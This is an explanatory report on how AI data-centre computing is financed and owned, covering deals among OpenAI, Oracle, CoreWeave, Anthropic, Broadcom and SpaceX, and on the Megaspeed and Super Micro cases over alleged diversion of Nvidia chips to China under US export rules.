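In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank (a Japanese investment company) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment firm) announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI. The name now covers several separate deals. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe put up the buildings, Oracle leases them and fills them with Nvidia chips, and OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. Nvidia sells the chips to Oracle or to the company that builds Oracle's servers.

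Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, according to Scott (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. Oracle has to buy the chips before OpenAI pays rent on them, and investors have doubted whether it could afford them. On 20 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had all the money it needed for the contract, as Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. The money comes from share and bond sales that month and from planned vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customer or lets it pay later, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

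Oracle's statement settles whether it can build the data centres, but not whether OpenAI can pay for them. The contract averages $60 billion a year. The Financial Times reported in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had heard $70 billion a few weeks earlier. The gap came from a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud partners. *Adding It Up*, a series of newsletter articles on AI companies' accounts (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), reports that shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell on the day of the Financial Times report, CoreWeave's by 8 percent and Oracle's by 6.

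### CoreWeave, from cryptocurrency to AI

Three commodities traders founded CoreWeave in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant running repetitive calculations on GPUs in exchange for new coins. When cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, they bought GPUs cheaply from miners who were quitting. They renamed the company in 2019 and began renting machines to visual-effects studios and machine-learning researchers.

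Ethereum stopped relying on miners in September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. Most of CoreWeave's mining cards were consumer GPUs of little use for training large AI models, so it had to buy data-centre chips such as the H100. But it knew how to run large numbers of GPUs, and it had a good relationship with Nvidia, which invested $100 million in CoreWeave in April 2023.

CoreWeave paid for most of the new chips with debt. It sets up a subsidiary that owns a batch of GPUs and holds the contract with the customer who will rent them. The subsidiary borrows against both, and the customer's rent repays the lenders. Lenders provided $2.3 billion this way in August 2023 and far more later. They care more about the customer's finances than CoreWeave's, because a five-year contract with Microsoft is good security even though CoreWeave is a young company.

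Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. Microsoft had turned to CoreWeave partly to meet OpenAI's needs, according to press reports, so some of the chips OpenAI used through Microsoft belonged to CoreWeave. OpenAI signed its own contract with CoreWeave in March 2025 and enlarged it twice that year, to $22.4 billion. Nvidia, already a supplier to CoreWeave and a shareholder in it, agreed in September 2025 to pay for capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers.

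A company with this much debt has little protection if rents fall. In November 2026 Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, saw limited near-term risk for the large cloud providers. He thought companies that mainly rent out computing power could face more pressure if the chip shortage eased, because they depend on expensive loans and continued demand (EconoTimes, *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers*, 2026).

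### Anthropic's investors and its minimum payments

Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through notes that convert into shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Zinner describes the terms on which Amazon and Google invested more in 2026. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030 if Anthropic reaches revenue targets and meets conditions in its computing contracts. Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares and will provide up to $15 billion more in $5 billion steps, each of which depends on a milestone for computing capacity.

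In return, Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion. These are minimum commitments, so Anthropic must pay for a fixed amount of service even if it doesn't use it all. If it used only $80 billion of Google's service by the end of the contract, it would still owe Google roughly $41 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

The customer accepts this because long commitments are much cheaper. In another instalment of *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared what data centre companies charge for a megawatt of capacity, a measure of the electricity that the chips can draw. CoreWeave charged about $40 million per megawatt per year on contracts of three to six months, while five-year contracts cost between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Building the capacity costs between $8.6 million and $11.4 million per megawatt per year when spread over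 five years, so the cheapest five-year contracts may do little more than cover that cost. A developer that signs for five years takes on the risk that it will not need the chips, and the supplier lowers its price in return.

Amazon and Google have limited influence as shareholders in Anthropic. Their agreements cap Amazon's stake at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, although each can waive its own cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of non-voting shares held mainly by strategic business partners. Under a test based on votes or majority ownership, Anthropic would have no parent company. As suppliers, however, Amazon and Google could do Anthropic serious harm. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that they compete with it and might put their own needs first. They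 might also learn about its business from the capacity it orders.

Anthropic has therefore looked for other suppliers. It has contracts with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and a commitment of about $11.6 billion over seven years with Akamai, a company best known for speeding up websites. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the equipment. According to AIStockWire, at the end of September Anthropic had signed leases that had not yet begun and would cost an estimated $451.2 billion. It can end some of them early, and others depend on the landlord obtaining finance or permits.

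### Chip makers that finance their customers

Broadcom helps Google design and produce TPUs, Google's alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Broadcom also leases chips to a subsidiary of Anthropic, and in March 2026 it agreed to accept promises to pay later for up to $42 billion of the rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

Rent is due each quarter. Instead of paying cash, Anthropic can issue a note, a formal promise to repay the amount with interest. Broadcom hands over no money, and Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent. The interest rate is 9 percent a year, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues the note during a breach of the agreement. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9 percent, $1 billion of rent postponed for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

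This lets Anthropic use the chips now and pay from later revenue. Broadcom may sell more chips this way, but if Anthropic fails, Broadcom loses both the unpaid rent and Anthropic's future orders.

Chip makers can also help their customers by offering them shares or buying theirs. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, in stages that depend partly on how many AMD chips OpenAI installs. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic arranged a separate $26 billion sale of its own shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an investment arm of TSMC. All seven companies make or design chips or chip parts, though Microsoft does so on a smaller scale. The sale depended on the public offering and other conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price* (2026).

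### Leases through a special-purpose company

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter from June 2026, describes a special-purpose company that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging for Anthropic. Such a company exists only to own one set of assets. This one would borrow about $36 billion, buy TPUs with the money and lease them to Anthropic for data centres in four US states. Anthropic's rent would repay the lenders. When Augment wrote about the deal, nobody had publicly confirmed that it had closed.

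Such a company keeps the debt separate from the developer's other finances. If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders could take the chips, lease or sell them to someone else, and pursue Anthropic for what it still owed on the lease. Used chips might sell for very little in a weak market. Broadcom therefore offered the safer group of lenders "residual-value support", a promise to cover some of the loss if the chips were worth less than expected.

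The developer may also be able to keep the loan off its balance sheet, because it has signed a lease rather than borrowed money. Investors who look only at the developer's debts can then underestimate how much it has promised to pay.

### xAI and Elon Musk's other companies

xAI started with a former appliance factory in Memphis. It had the first cluster of its Colossus data centre running in 122 days, according to SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus, and later built Colossus II nearby. By March 2026 the two sites provided about one gigawatt of computing capacity. SpaceX counts $12.7 billion of capital spending on AI in 2025, up from $5.6 billion in 2024. It spent another $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports.

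Musk has moved chips, money and ownership between his companies. According to Nvidia emails that CNBC published in 2024, he redirected 12,000 H100s reserved for the carmaker Tesla to the social network X, which worked closely with xAI. In exchange, Tesla was to receive later deliveries meant for X. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on. Anyone relying on Nvidia's original orders to locate those chips would have placed them at the wrong company.

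SpaceX and Tesla each invested about $2 billion in xAI. xAI bought X in March 2025 in exchange for shares, and SpaceX completed its merger with xAI in February 2026, according to Tunguz's analysis of the prospectus. That merger was also paid for in shares, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, so the Memphis chips changed owner without being sold. As with High-Flyer and DeepSeek, one person could decide which company got the machines. But Tesla has millions of other shareholders, who can object if Musk favours a company in which they own nothing.

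xAI obtained some of the chips through a special-purpose company. Press reports in October 2025 described a plan for such a company to raise up to $20 billion, buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for five years, with Nvidia among its investors. Valor Equity Partners, whose founder sits on SpaceX's board, organised the plan. SpaceX's accounts show about $4.5 billion of debts and leases owed to a related party at the end of 2025, up from none a year earlier. These probably come from that plan.

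By then SpaceX had more capacity than xAI needed. In May 2026 it agreed to rent part of both Memphis sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month while training xAI's next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. After further agreements, Anthropic expected its payments to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. Computing leases helped lift SpaceX's AI revenue above that of Starlink, its satellite internet business, in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026).

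### Who loses if demand falls

The SpaceX contracts show that the owner of the chips, their user and whoever bears the losses can be different parties. SpaceX owns the Nvidia GPUs, according to Forlini, and has to pay for them whatever happens. Anthropic rents them. Much of the money comes from Anthropic's own customers, many of whom can cut their usage or leave with little notice, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

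If demand for Claude fell sharply in the spring of 2027 and Anthropic gave notice on all its SpaceX contracts on 1 April, it would pay about $9.3 billion for another three months and leave at the end of June. The first contracts run to May 2029. If the others run at least that long, SpaceX would lose 23 months of rent at $3.1 billion a month, or about $71 billion. It could train Grok on the idle chips or look for another tenant, but rents might well fall everywhere at the same time. SpaceX's shareholders would bear the loss first. Its lenders would be at risk only if SpaceX could no longer pay its debts, which stood at $29.1 billion in March 2026.

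The same fall in demand would hurt Anthropic's shareholders first, because Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments under its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. These suppliers would lose money on the contracts only if Anthropic could not pay. Google and Amazon would also lose part of the value of their shares in Anthropic and their loans to it.

The short notice period is a risk for Anthropic if demand rises, because SpaceX can also end the contracts and has told investors that it might want the capacity back for its own projects. If SpaceX ended them, Anthropic would have three months to replace a large part of its computing power, probably at the high prices charged for short contracts.

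### The concern about circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular because the same money can count as an investment in a developer and then as a supplier's sales. They worry that a supplier whose revenue grows because it is funding its own customers may look healthier than it is, which can attract more investment into data centres than final customers will ever pay for. They also worry that if a customer fails, a chip maker that has bought its shares or lent it money will lose both the investment and the orders. This happened to telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent in 2001, when many of the young phone companies they had lent to went bankrupt.

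The European Central Bank estimated in November 2026 that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, according to EconoTimes. It warned that these can burden a company much as debt does. The bank drew comparisons with the dot-com and subprime bubbles but did not conclude that AI was a bubble.

The companies reply that the demand is real. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that it did not rely on financing its customers to increase its sales. Anthropic points to its revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against $5.6 billion spent on computing. It is also ordinary for an investor to supply early funding in exchange for shares and a long-term customer, provided that the customer eventually finds money elsewhere.

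Most of the money Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon and Google does have to come from elsewhere. Amazon has invested about $13 billion and may add $15 billion, but even the full $28 billion would cover only a quarter of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Google's 2026 agreement, worth up to $30 billion, would also cover about a quarter of Anthropic's contract with Google. If the critics are right about Anthropic, the reason is more likely the size of its spending commitments than its investors' money coming back to them.

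By the time of its public offering, Anthropic had committed about $900.9 billion, of which about $70.7 billion falls due within a year. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including just under $17 billion in the third quarter. A year at the third quarter's rate would bring in about $68 billion, not quite enough to cover the computing bills, let alone salaries. Anthropic therefore depends on further growth or on investors' money, and it has plenty of that money for now. It raised about $79 billion for itself in the offering, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

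### What the sales records show

In the cases above, a chip maker's sales records would list Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave, SpaceX, a special-purpose company or a manufacturer that builds their servers. OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly appear, although they are among the world's largest users of AI chips.

The suppliers' public accounts fill only some of the gaps. In a November instalment of *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and landlords, and found eighteen relationships. The two parties named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus but called it "Customer B" in a later quarterly report. Alphabet, Google's parent, disclosed a $20 billion financing commitment to "a private company".

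These companies were not necessarily hiding anything. US securities law requires a company to disclose what matters to its own investors, and a contract worth $16.5 billion a year is only about 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue. Akamai described its much smaller contract with Anthropic because it brings in 39 percent as much revenue as all of Akamai's existing business. A supplier's size therefore strongly affects whether the public learns who uses its chips.

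Adding up the records from both sides can also cause double counting, because a cloud company may lease a data centre and rent the same capacity to a developer. AIStockWire keeps leases in a separate table to avoid counting the money twice, and anyone who counts chips has to make a similar correction.

All of these arrangements are lawful, and the chips in these examples are mostly in the United States, where a new tenant needs no export licence. Anthropic had to publish its contracts because it was selling shares, but a private developer abroad could use the same kinds of lease without telling anyone.

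### Microsoft and G42

The US government used chip licences to influence the other partnerships of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. The company had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42 because of such ties.

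G42 needed American chips, and since late 2023 exporting the most advanced ones to the Emirates had required a licence. G42 announced that it had sold its Chinese investments and would remove its Huawei equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its services on Azure. The two companies also signed an agreement on security and the uses of the technology, after consulting the US and Emirati governments.

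Most of the chips that followed belonged to Microsoft. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration had since approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or roughly 19,000 H100s by total processing performance. Microsoft uses the chips to offer AI models to customers in the region, and Khazna, a data centre company within G42's group, provides buildings for the expansion. An export record would list Microsoft as both exporter and recipient. Later that month the Commerce Department also allowed G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or the equivalent, in its own name.

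G42 probably decided to move away from China more because of the licences than because of Microsoft's stake. Microsoft had a minority stake and one board seat, so it could not have ordered G42 to sell anything, whereas the Commerce Department could refuse the next shipment. The minority stake also does not make Microsoft G42's parent, so it does not qualify G42 for the exemption for companies with a US parent in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

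It is harder to tell how completely G42 broke with China. Press reports later in 2024 indicated that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm in Sheikh Tahnoon's network of companies, had taken over the fund holding G42's Chinese investments. G42 could then truthfully say it no longer owned them, though Sheikh Tahnoon still had influence over both firms.

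## Megaspeed, the former subsidiary of a Chinese games company

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, was a subsidiary of a Chinese games company before it changed owners twice in 2023. It then became one of Nvidia's large customers. On 8 December 2026, US prosecutors alleged that it had helped send Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and no court has ruled on the allegation. Its ownership matters as much as the location of its chips, because since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a Singapore company with a Chinese parent.

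### From 7Road to Tan Yong Pong

ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) traces Megaspeed's ownership. It began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese video game developer, which incorporated it in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International. In March 2023 it changed its name to Megaspeed, and all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Huang Le is the Chinese name of the businesswoman Alice Huang. By November 2023 she was no longer listed as a director, and all her shares had passed to a holding company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean businessman also known as James Tan. Megaspeed reportedly became an Nvidia partner within days of the second transfer.

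On paper, Megaspeed went from Chinese to Singaporean ownership in about eight months, but it is less clear that control moved with the shares. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes Huang as the company's "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers" when police investigated her in 2025. The police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025, which implies she had some role for nearly two years after she stopped being a listed director.

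In May 2026, Culper Research, a short seller (an investor that profits when a share price falls), quoted a Megaspeed employee as saying that Huang was "actually still our boss". This is weak evidence by itself, because the employee is anonymous and Culper had money at stake. The police account is much stronger evidence, at least for the period up to the summer of 2025.

Cheong and Lim (2025), in *The Megaspeed Mystery*, went to the address of Monster Investment, a company Tan owns, and found a co-working space whose receptionist had no record of the company. The New York Times published an investigation of Megaspeed on 9 October 2025, and the US senator Tom Cotton (2025) summarised it in a letter to the Commerce Secretary four days later. He wrote that Megaspeed's executives were mostly in China, that Tan was its chief executive and lived in Shanghai, and that the offices in Singapore and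 Malaysia were nearly empty.

Accounts of 7Road also differ. Cotton calls it a cloud company owned by the Chinese government, while Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes a games company with ties to the state. The difference matters politically but not under the export rules discussed next, which treat private and state-owned Chinese parents alike.

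### The headquarters test

BIS introduced the headquarters test in its October 2023 rule on chips, and the test took effect on 17 November 2023. Until then, the controls on AI chips had depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy H100s for a data centre there. Under the new test, a controlled chip needs a licence for any destination if the company receiving it, or that company's ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain), has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country in Group D:5.

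The test is where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. It sets no ownership percentage and does not consider an individual owner's nationality. Evidence of where a headquarters is includes the registered address, where the senior managers work, where they approve purchases and control the money, and whose instructions the staff follow. An exporter can look up an address in minutes, but needs the customer's cooperation to learn most of the rest.

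| Period | Owner | Result under the headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to March 2023 | 7Road, in China | Chinese, but BIS had not yet introduced the test |
| March to about November 2023 | Huang Le Limited, in the British Virgin Islands | Unclear: it depends on where people ran the company, and the test applied only from 17 November |
| From about November 2023 | A holding company belonging to Tan Yong Pong | Singaporean on paper, but open to dispute |

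The middle period is unclear because a company registered in the British Virgin Islands often has no staff or office there. Singapore's government describes Huang as a Hong Kong resident, and the chip rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If she ran Huang Le Limited from Hong Kong, the parent's headquarters was arguably in China throughout.

The last period matters most because it covers nearly all of Megaspeed's large purchases. The company could have counted as Chinese despite its Singaporean owner in two ways. Its managers might have run it, or Tan's holding company, from mainland China or Hong Kong. Or Tan might have held the shares on Huang's behalf, in which case investigators could argue that the real parent was a company of Huang's. The evidence that executives lived in China supports the first possibility, and the police findings about Huang's role make the second worth investigating.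 Neither is conclusive, because executives of genuine Singapore companies sometimes live abroad, and a former owner can remain as chief executive without owning any of the company.

The second transfer came within weeks of the October 2023 rule, so the owners may have wanted to avoid the new test. But 7Road had given up the company seven months before the rule appeared, and investors had other reasons to set up an AI cloud business in 2023.

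### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing about 136,000 chips, by November 2025, according to customs data that Bloomberg analysed that December. That is about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for a recent Nvidia data-centre chip and its share of a server. If all the chips were H100s or H200s, the total would be nearly seven times the 20,000 H100-equivalents in the minutes attributed to DeepSeek's founder, and higher if some were Blackwells.

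Other figures are consistent with purchases on this scale. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed's purchases made up nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about 115 billion dollars in the year to January 2025, and 2 percent of that is about 2.3 billion. ABC News reports that Singapore company records show Megaspeed had total assets of almost 3 billion dollars at the end of 2024, roughly 90 times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware describes the company as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia.

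Some of the hardware passed through a US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, rather than coming directly from Nvidia.

Megaspeed's assets rose 90-fold to 3 billion dollars, which means they were only about 33 million dollars at the end of 2023, so somebody must have lent or advanced most of the money. Prosecutors now allege that Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who owns and runs a Chinese electronics company, financed server purchases for Megaspeed. The headquarters test does not cover lenders, so a company that financed all its chips with Chinese money would still pass if it and its parent were headquartered outside China.

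### Imports and inspections

Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed had imported more chips than Nvidia saw during its inspections. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials noticed that the imports were too large for the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed.

Investigators can roughly check whether a company's known data centres could power all its chips. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s up to about 14, so 136,000 chips would need between 170 and 250 megawatts, before any allowance for cooling. Data centres of that size are hard to hide because they need large grid connections. If the company's known sites can supply only half that power, many of its chips must be switched off, in storage or somewhere else.

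That still does not prove the chips are in China. Suppose customs records list 100,000 chips and inspectors count 60,000. The records might include 10,000 chips twice, because the same servers entered Singapore and then Malaysia. Another 15,000 might be in boxes until a building is finished, and 5,000 might have arrived after the inspection. That would leave 10,000 unexplained. Megaspeed might have sold them lawfully to another company in the region, or somebody might have sent them to China.

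The chips in this case may have been in storage. According to Cotton's summary of the New York Times report, US officials visited a Malaysian data centre and found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. Those chips were in the right country on the day of the visit, but boxed chips are easier to ship onward than chips in working servers.

A count that matches the records is not conclusive either. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for inspections after the real ones had gone to China. If so, inspectors who counted machines without testing them would have found nothing missing. Serial numbers are better evidence, particularly if a chip on a seller's delivery list turns up in China. Location checks built into the chips could also help. Otherwise, investigators need shipping documents or messages between the people involved. The December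 2026 indictment relies partly on such messages.

The discrepancy gave the authorities good reason to look for the chips, but they could not work out from it how many had reached China. If Nanos, Patel and Sherman are right that the restricted Nvidia chips in China need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, even all 136,000 would be a minority of them.

### Two ways to break the rules

Press coverage of Megaspeed has focused on whether its chips went to China. Under the headquarters test, sales to Megaspeed could have been unlawful even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

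| | Megaspeed's headquarters, and its parent's, outside China | Either headquarters in China |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips stayed in Southeast Asia** | No licence needed because of the headquarters test | A licence needed for each sale from 17 November 2023 |
| **Chips went to China** | A licence needed for the shipment to China | A licence needed for both the sale and the shipment |

The upper left case was generally lawful until the November 2026 rule added licence requirements for Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed could rent the chips to customers in China over a network, and a large cloud company could legitimately serve Chinese customers from Malaysia. The other three cases would be violations if nobody had obtained the required licence.

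The two possible violations would also involve different people. If a genuinely Singaporean company secretly sent servers to China, the main offenders would be the people who arranged the shipment, and the original seller might not have known. If the company was Chinese all along, the sellers needed a licence to ship to it and could face civil penalties for shipping without one, even if they had believed what the company told them.

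Criminal cases need more proof, because a prosecutor must show that the defendant broke the law wilfully. That is one reason to expect prosecutors to concentrate on shipments. False papers and secret deliveries suggest that those involved knew they were breaking the law, whereas people could honestly disagree about where a company is headquartered.

### The investigations before the indictment

The Commerce Department's investigation began in 2024. The government disclosed this only in November 2026, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), after reports about Megaspeed had attracted wide attention. Nvidia knew of official interest in the company well before then. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026) reports that, according to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, US authorities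 sought records relating to Megaspeed in late 2024. In May 2025 BIS asked Nvidia for a broad set of its sales records on Megaspeed, and the following month Nvidia put the company on its no-sale list.

Singapore's police and customs service had begun their own investigation in February 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the police were looking for false declarations about server purchases, which can be a crime there regardless of US law. The Ministry of Home Affairs says that no foreign government asked for the investigation, and that Singapore did not know of American interest in Megaspeed until 24 June 2025.

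On that day BIS carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods have reached their declared user and place. Megaspeed had agreed to the visit, and Huang was present. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the check took place in Singapore. This location limited what BIS could learn about the servers, which the ministry said had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia. Singapore's police interviewed Huang the same day and took her passport.

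The police wanted to know whether the servers had gone on from Malaysia to another country, contrary to what the buyers had declared. Documents in Singapore could not settle this, so the police asked the United States and other governments for information, particularly records from Super Micro Computer, the Californian company that had supplied servers. The ministry complains that Super Micro gave only limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 have brought little help. The Americans may have been protecting their own criminal case, in which they charged two people connected with Super Micro in March 2026.

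In February 2026 Singapore's police decided they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information about her role, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

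Singapore has charged four people and four companies in cases involving server purchases, but not Megaspeed. The four companies are Luxuriate Your Life and three members of the Aperia Group (Singapore Police Force, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* that Malaysia is also checking whether chips that Megaspeed's local unit imported went elsewhere.

BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Licence applications for all seven now face a presumption of denial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses, or would do so later. BIS did not have to prove that the companies had diverted chips, and it did not state in the listing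 that they had.

The seven listings include "7Road International" as another name for both the Singapore and Thai companies. BIS had a practical reason to name so many companies, because listing a parent does not automatically restrict its subsidiaries while the Affiliates Rule is suspended. A Megaspeed subsidiary that BIS left out could have kept buying. The listings cut off new supplies but do not remove chips the companies already have.

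Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, responded the next day that his country would continue its own investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### The Super Micro prosecution

The criminal case began without any public mention of Megaspeed's role. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The men were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager there; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors valued the Nvidia technology in the case at 2.5 billion dollars.

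On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the original charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment* (2026) names Shao as the new defendant, alongside Liaw and Chang. Prosecutors allege that Shao ordered servers through his own companies to hide that they were for Megaspeed and customers in China, and that he coordinated shipments to China. They also allege that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military.

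In this account, the buyer on the invoice was a front for Megaspeed, which was itself buying for somebody else. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse the defendants of misleading Super Micro about where the servers were going. The alleged methods included a pass-through company and the dummy servers already mentioned. Liaw also allegedly pressed Super Micro's compliance staff, who had raised concerns about suspicious purchases, to finish their reviews faster.

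The indictment quotes a message that Liaw allegedly sent to Shao in July 2025, when Super Micro began accepting orders for a new allocation of servers: "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" That would be about 2,000 chips if each server held eight. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list the month before. If any such orders were for Megaspeed, the list could have stopped them only if someone had connected Shao's companies to Megaspeed.

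Adding the 2.5 billion dollars in this case to the 4.6 billion in the customs data would be misleading, because the 2.5 billion covers the whole alleged scheme, which had other customers, and some of the same servers may be in both totals. Servers that Shao's companies ordered and sent straight to China, however, would not have appeared among Megaspeed's imports in Southeast Asia. The customs data could therefore overstate how many chips Megaspeed diverted and still omit some of those the indictment describes.

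Prosecutors now allege that Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud business while helping to divert Nvidia technology to China. This accusation is much more definite than the one in the Entity List notice two weeks earlier. The indictment charges three individuals, but not Megaspeed or Super Micro. It neither names Alice Huang nor accuses her of wrongdoing, but it refers several times to an "Owner-1" who, according to Gulf News, appears to match her description. If Owner-1 is Huang, prosecutors regard her as an owner of a company that has nominally belonged to Tan since 2023.

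Shao faces three charges of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the US government. The charges carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026). Shao and Chang are fugitives. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.

Sun's guilty plea in October 2026 is the only admission in the case so far. He entered it before prosecutors publicly tied the scheme to Megaspeed, so it does not by itself establish anything about the company. Super Micro says that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the government.

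Megaspeed issued its most detailed denial on 15 November, before the new indictment. It told the Associated Press that it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and that the claims in the media lacked verifiable evidence, but it did not respond to individual allegations. It said it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. A separate statement under Tan's name said the company had cooperated with BIS inspections.

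### Nvidia's checks on its customer

Nvidia says it has found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. According to Gulf News, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeated this to US lawmakers in early December 2026 but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter in light of the government's statements. Prosecutors had not yet unsealed the new charges.

Nvidia also points out that it cut Megaspeed off in 2025. That was about half a year after the first records request that Teter described, and a month after the second. A seller cannot tell from a records request what investigators suspect, and a company that dropped every customer the government asked about would lose some innocent ones. But such a request is a reason to look harder at a customer that had almost no assets at the end of 2023 and was soon buying billions of dollars' worth of chips.

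Nvidia could have learned from public company records that Megaspeed had recently had a Chinese parent, had changed owners twice in one year, and had a new owner whose holding company took over just as the headquarters test was introduced. None of this proved a violation. But under US export law, a seller can have "knowledge" if it deliberately ignores warning signs, so it matters what Nvidia asked about Megaspeed's ownership and what it was told.

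A supplier's managers may know things about a customer that the supplier's records don't contain. If a manager has a personal relationship with somebody who runs the customer, that is a conflict of interest when the supplier decides whether to keep selling to it. The relationship could also give the manager information about who controls the customer.

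## Inspur and the 50 percent ownership rule

BIS put Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker, on the Entity List in March 2023. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell American technology to the parent company, but the requirement did not automatically cover its subsidiaries. BIS listed six of them two years later. Aivres, Inspur's affiliate in California, supplied some of Megaspeed's hardware and was still unlisted in September 2026.

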